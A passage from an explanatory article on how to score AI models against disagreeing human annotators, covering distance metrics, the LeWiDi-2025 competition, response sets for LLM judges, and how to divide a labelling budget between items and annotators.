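Only scoring against the label distribution distinguishes model X from model Y. Manhattan distance sums the absolute differences between the model's probability for each label and the share of annotators who chose it. For Y this is |0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40| = 0.70, and for X it is 0. The maximum distance is 2.

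Cross-entropy instead penalises a model for giving a low probability to labels that people chose. If p is the model's probability for "manipulative", then for this reply:

cross-entropy = −(0.60 × ln p + 0.40 × ln(1 − p))

X's cross-entropy is about 0.67 and Y's is about 1.23, where lower is better. X matches the annotators perfectly but doesn't score zero, because the lowest possible cross-entropy rises with the disagreement among annotators. Even a perfect model will therefore have a worse average on a benchmark with more disputed items. If a model gives a label a probability of 1, the penalty is infinite if even one annotator chose a different label. Software has to cap that penalty, and Bazaid and Zubiaga decided against cross-entropy as a main measure because the choice of cap would have affected their results.

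These calculations treat 0.60 as the true share, but it comes from only five annotators, so its standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 5), or about 0.22. The 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.95, which is barely narrow enough to exclude Y's answer.

Averaging over many replies does not remove the noise that sampling annotators adds to the Manhattan distance. Suppose that 60% of all users would call each reply manipulative, and a model always answers 0.60. Its distance will average 0.33 against random panels of five and 0.17 against panels of 20. A builder who expects a perfect model to score zero will underrate every model.

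With a small panel, the worse model can even get the better score. If 90% of users would call a reply manipulative, a panel of five will usually be unanimous. A model that answers 1.00 will average a distance of 0.20, while one that correctly answers 0.90 will average 0.24. Squared error, which squares the gap between the model's probability and the annotators' share, avoids this problem. The noise from a small panel adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so the correct answer scores best on average. Squared error is therefore the safer choice when there are few annotators per item.

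The share also depends on who counts as having voted. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three annotators marked emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them labelled only 184. That annotator's average F1 with each of the others is about 0.08 if blanks count as "no emotion", and 0.38 to 0.39 on the 184 sentences alone. Ohman and Koufakou treated the blanks as missing. If the other two both marked fear in a sentence that the third left blank, the share for fear is 100% under their rule and 67% if the blank counts as "no emotion".

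### A competition in predicting disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements competition tests how well systems can predict such distributions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams. Earlier rounds scored systems with cross-entropy, but the organisers dropped it for this round after Giulia Rizzi, who is one of them, and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can behave counterintuitively.

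Teams could predict the label distribution for each item, the label that each annotator would choose, or both. For the two datasets with categories, the organisers scored distributions by Manhattan distance and individual annotators' labels by the share that were wrong. For the other two datasets, which use rating scales, they scored distributions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to match the annotators' distribution. If every annotator chose 6, a prediction of 5 has a distance of 1 and a prediction of 1 has a distance of 5.

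One pair of questions in the paraphrase dataset shows why a distribution can be more useful than an average. Four annotators rated how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same thing, from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4, so the average of 1.25 doesn't represent any annotator's view.

The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better, and the units differ between rows.

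| Dataset | Items | Distribution: best system / baseline | Individual labels: best system / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 0.75 / 1.17 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 18,778 | 0.42 / 0.52 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 0.98 / 3.23 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 0.23 / 0.60 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

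Opt-ICL, the overall winner on both tasks, fine-tuned a language model and included as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which also learned from annotators' earlier labels. All three leading teams predicted each individual's label first, then combined those predictions into a distribution. Opt-ICL benefited greatly from annotators' earlier labels but hardly at all from their demographic details, although another team's smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. A benchmark builder who publishes labels under stable annotator codes may therefore give developers most of what they need without revealing anyone's age or background.

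Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder for irony. The winning team got 28.9% of them wrong, against 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the irony dataset's 506 annotators made the task difficult, but several teams clearly beat the baseline on the sarcasm dataset, which has 872.

The large gains on the two smallest datasets are less impressive than they look. The same four people labelled each of those datasets and explained their labels in writing, and the leading systems used these explanations, which can easily reveal the label. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict a new annotator's labels.

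### When one person accepts several labels

A single annotator may also think that more than one label is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced choices with response sets, in which people mark every label that could reasonably apply, and argue that forcing an annotator who sees several reasonable labels to pick one can mislead a builder who is selecting an automatic judge.

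Suppose 100 people read the good-night reply. Thirty accept only "manipulative", 40 accept only "not manipulative", and 30 accept both. If those last 30 all choose "not manipulative" when forced, the count is 30 to 70. Now consider two automatic judges:

- One judge's response sets match people's exactly, but when forced it chooses "manipulative" whenever both labels fit. Its count is 60 to 40, so it looks badly wrong.
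- The other judge never accepts both labels, and gives "manipulative" 30% of the time. Its count matches people's forced choices exactly.

A builder who compares judges using forced choices will pick the one that misses the ambiguity. Collecting more forced choices will not help, because many different mixtures of response sets produce the same count. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only if the form specifies how to answer when several labels fit, for example by offering a "maybe" option.

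In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, judges chosen through forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen through response sets. The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gave the figure as 34%. On a toxic-comment task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight judges under forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Under response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

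The toxicity example needs some caution because the dataset's original raters each chose a single option. In the first version, Guerdan and colleagues assumed various values for the share of raters answering "not toxic" or "hard to say" who would also have accepted "toxic". Of the five judges in that analysis, Sonnet was the most consistent with people if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small if it was 30% or more. The reversal therefore depended on a share that the dataset did not contain. A builder can measure it by asking raters for response sets on a sample of items.

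Response sets can also serve as an answer key, with any label in the set counting as correct. This works badly for yes-or-no questions, because when both labels are acceptable, either answer is marked correct. It is more useful when there are more categories. For a post in the Arabic anxiety benchmark, a set might allow two of the six categories and still rule out the other four.

### Agreed and disputed items

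A single average can also hide where a model makes errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga kept all three labels for each of their 6,731 comments, and the annotators all agreed on 65.9% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra and the two trained models differed from the majority label on 30–45% of the disputed comments, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones.

The models' errors on unanimous comments are clearer evidence of a fault than their errors on disputed ones, even though the disputed comments look like their main weakness. When the panel splits two to one, a randomly chosen member disagrees with the majority 33% of the time, about as often as the better models do.

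Separating comments by vote also showed that models with similar scores made opposite errors. Across all three dialects, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.80, and the better of the trained models had 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra erred most often on comments that only one annotator had called sexist, labelling more than half of them sexist. The trained models erred most often on comments that two annotators had called sexist. They also missed 12–26% of the comments that all three had called sexist, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3–11%. GPT-5.6 Terra would therefore suit a platform that worries more about missing abuse than about removing legitimate comments.

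Training on vote shares instead of majority labels usually brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. A model can produce this pattern by giving less extreme probabilities for every comment, without identifying which ones people dispute. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether models could identify disputed comments, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.67, while a simple model based on word frequencies scored about 0.60.

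Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, separated questions instead of items. Annotators had answered five questions about 300 TikTok posts connected with a state election in Saxony. They agreed well on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, with alphas of 0.81 and 0.74. On intolerance and two kinds of entertainment, alpha ranged from 0.38 to 0.55. Ruiz and colleagues used F1 for the first two questions and compared distributions for the other three. The table shows one question of each kind:

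| Model family and question | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: concerns Saxony? (F1, higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3: intolerant? (squared error, lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL: concerns Saxony? (F1) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL: intolerant? (squared error) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The medium-sized models came closest to the annotators on intolerance, and Ruiz and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine how well a model reflects disagreement. But ranking the models by size means little if always answering 50% beats most of them. That constant answer would give a squared error of at most 0.25, whatever the annotators said. The small and large Gemma models had higher errors than that on intolerance, and all six models did on whether a post was mainly entertainment.

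These results may be partly due to how Ruiz and colleagues obtained the probabilities. They ran each model five times and took the share of "yes" answers, so a model that gives the same answer every time gets a probability of 0 or 1. They suggest that training models to follow instructions makes their answers more consistent across runs. Builders who publish distribution scores should explain how they obtained each model's probabilities and include the score of a constant 50% answer for comparison.

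### More items or more annotators

Suppose the company can afford 1,000 labels. The best way to divide them depends on whether it wants to know the chatbot's overall rate of manipulation or the share of users who object to each reply. For the overall rate, if every label comes from a different person:

squared standard error = (variance between replies / number of replies) + (variance within replies / number of labels)

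The number of labels is fixed, so only more replies can reduce the error. The table assumes that half of all possible labels are "manipulative", and that the true share varies between replies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. This gives variances of 0.09 between replies and 0.16 within them.

| Design | Standard error of the overall rate | Typical standard error of one reply's share |
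|---|---|---|
| 1,000 replies, 1 label each | 1.6 points | 40 points |
| 500 replies, 2 labels each | 1.8 points | 28 points |
| 200 replies, 5 labels each | 2.5 points | 18 points |
| 50 replies, 20 labels each | 4.4 points | 9 points |

Collecting one label per item gives the best estimate of the overall rate but no evidence about disagreement. Collecting two per item reduces precision only slightly and at least lets the company measure agreement.

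*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses a similar design for a different task, in which crowdworkers check explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. The researchers chose to have two raters label each of 90 inputs per explanation, which cost about $0.70 at $0.004 per label. When they combined the ratings with another model's predictions, one rater per input did almost as well as two.

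The standard error is larger if the same few people label everything. Suppose annotators' personal rates of choosing "manipulative" vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If only A and B label the 500 replies, the standard error of the overall rate rises from 1.8 points to about 7, and adding replies will hardly reduce it. If 20 people share the work, the standard error is about 3 points.

Statistical tests that ignore these personal differences can make a small panel look adequate. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined this with DICES, the chatbot-safety ratings with many annotators per conversation. The best number of raters per item for detecting a difference in mean absolute error was 40 when the analysis drew raters separately for each item, and 100 when it tracked the same raters across items. Tracking raters also increased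 the total number of labels needed to reach a significant result.

Clearer instructions can also reduce the number of ratings needed per item. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item was enough to select a good judge if the form included instructions for items with several reasonable labels. Without those instructions, selecting an equally good judge took three ratings per item.

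### When a rule should decide

A critic could object that a safety benchmark should not reward a model for reproducing people's opinions. Suppose two of five annotators overlook a veiled threat. A model that gives "threat" a probability of 0.60 matches the annotators' split and has a Manhattan distance of 0, while a model that gives it 0.95 has a distance of 0.70. If the labels are meant to apply a policy, the two annotators were mistaken, and the score rewards the first model for matching their mistake.

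A benchmark that enforces a policy should use the adjudicated label for its main score. But some standards depend on predicting how people will react. For example, a company might rule that no reply may seem manipulative to more than 20% of users. A reply that 40% of users find manipulative would pass a majority vote but fail that standard. To apply the standard, the company needs a model that can estimate this percentage, and only scoring the model against the distribution of annotators' labels tests whether it can. Guerdan and colleagues similarly let whoever uses a judge model decide whether an item that could be toxic should count as toxic.

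Annotators can also disagree about how to apply a written standard. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026), four students scored answers about COVID-19 from people in Ecuador and Peru against official health guidance. Their agreement on the seven main questions, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.42 to 0.70. Urban respondents scored higher than rural ones overall (0.70 against 0.64), but rural respondents scored higher on questions with medium agreement.

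Kellert and colleagues conclude that averaging over all the questions can hide such reversals. That is a good reason to report results by level of agreement, but it doesn't show that disagreement caused the reversal, because each level contains different questions. Rural respondents may have known more about the topics at the middle level.

Keeping every label does not settle what the standard should be. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in this field describe how models treat different groups but do not specify how models should treat them. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had labelled sexist against the majority label and that both trained models had classified correctly. Of these, 35 told women how to dress or behave on religious grounds, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 "not sexist". A platform that prohibits telling women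 how to dress might agree with GPT-5.6 Terra's label for many of those 23. It would have to write that rule into the guidelines, because no method of combining three identical labels could produce a different one.
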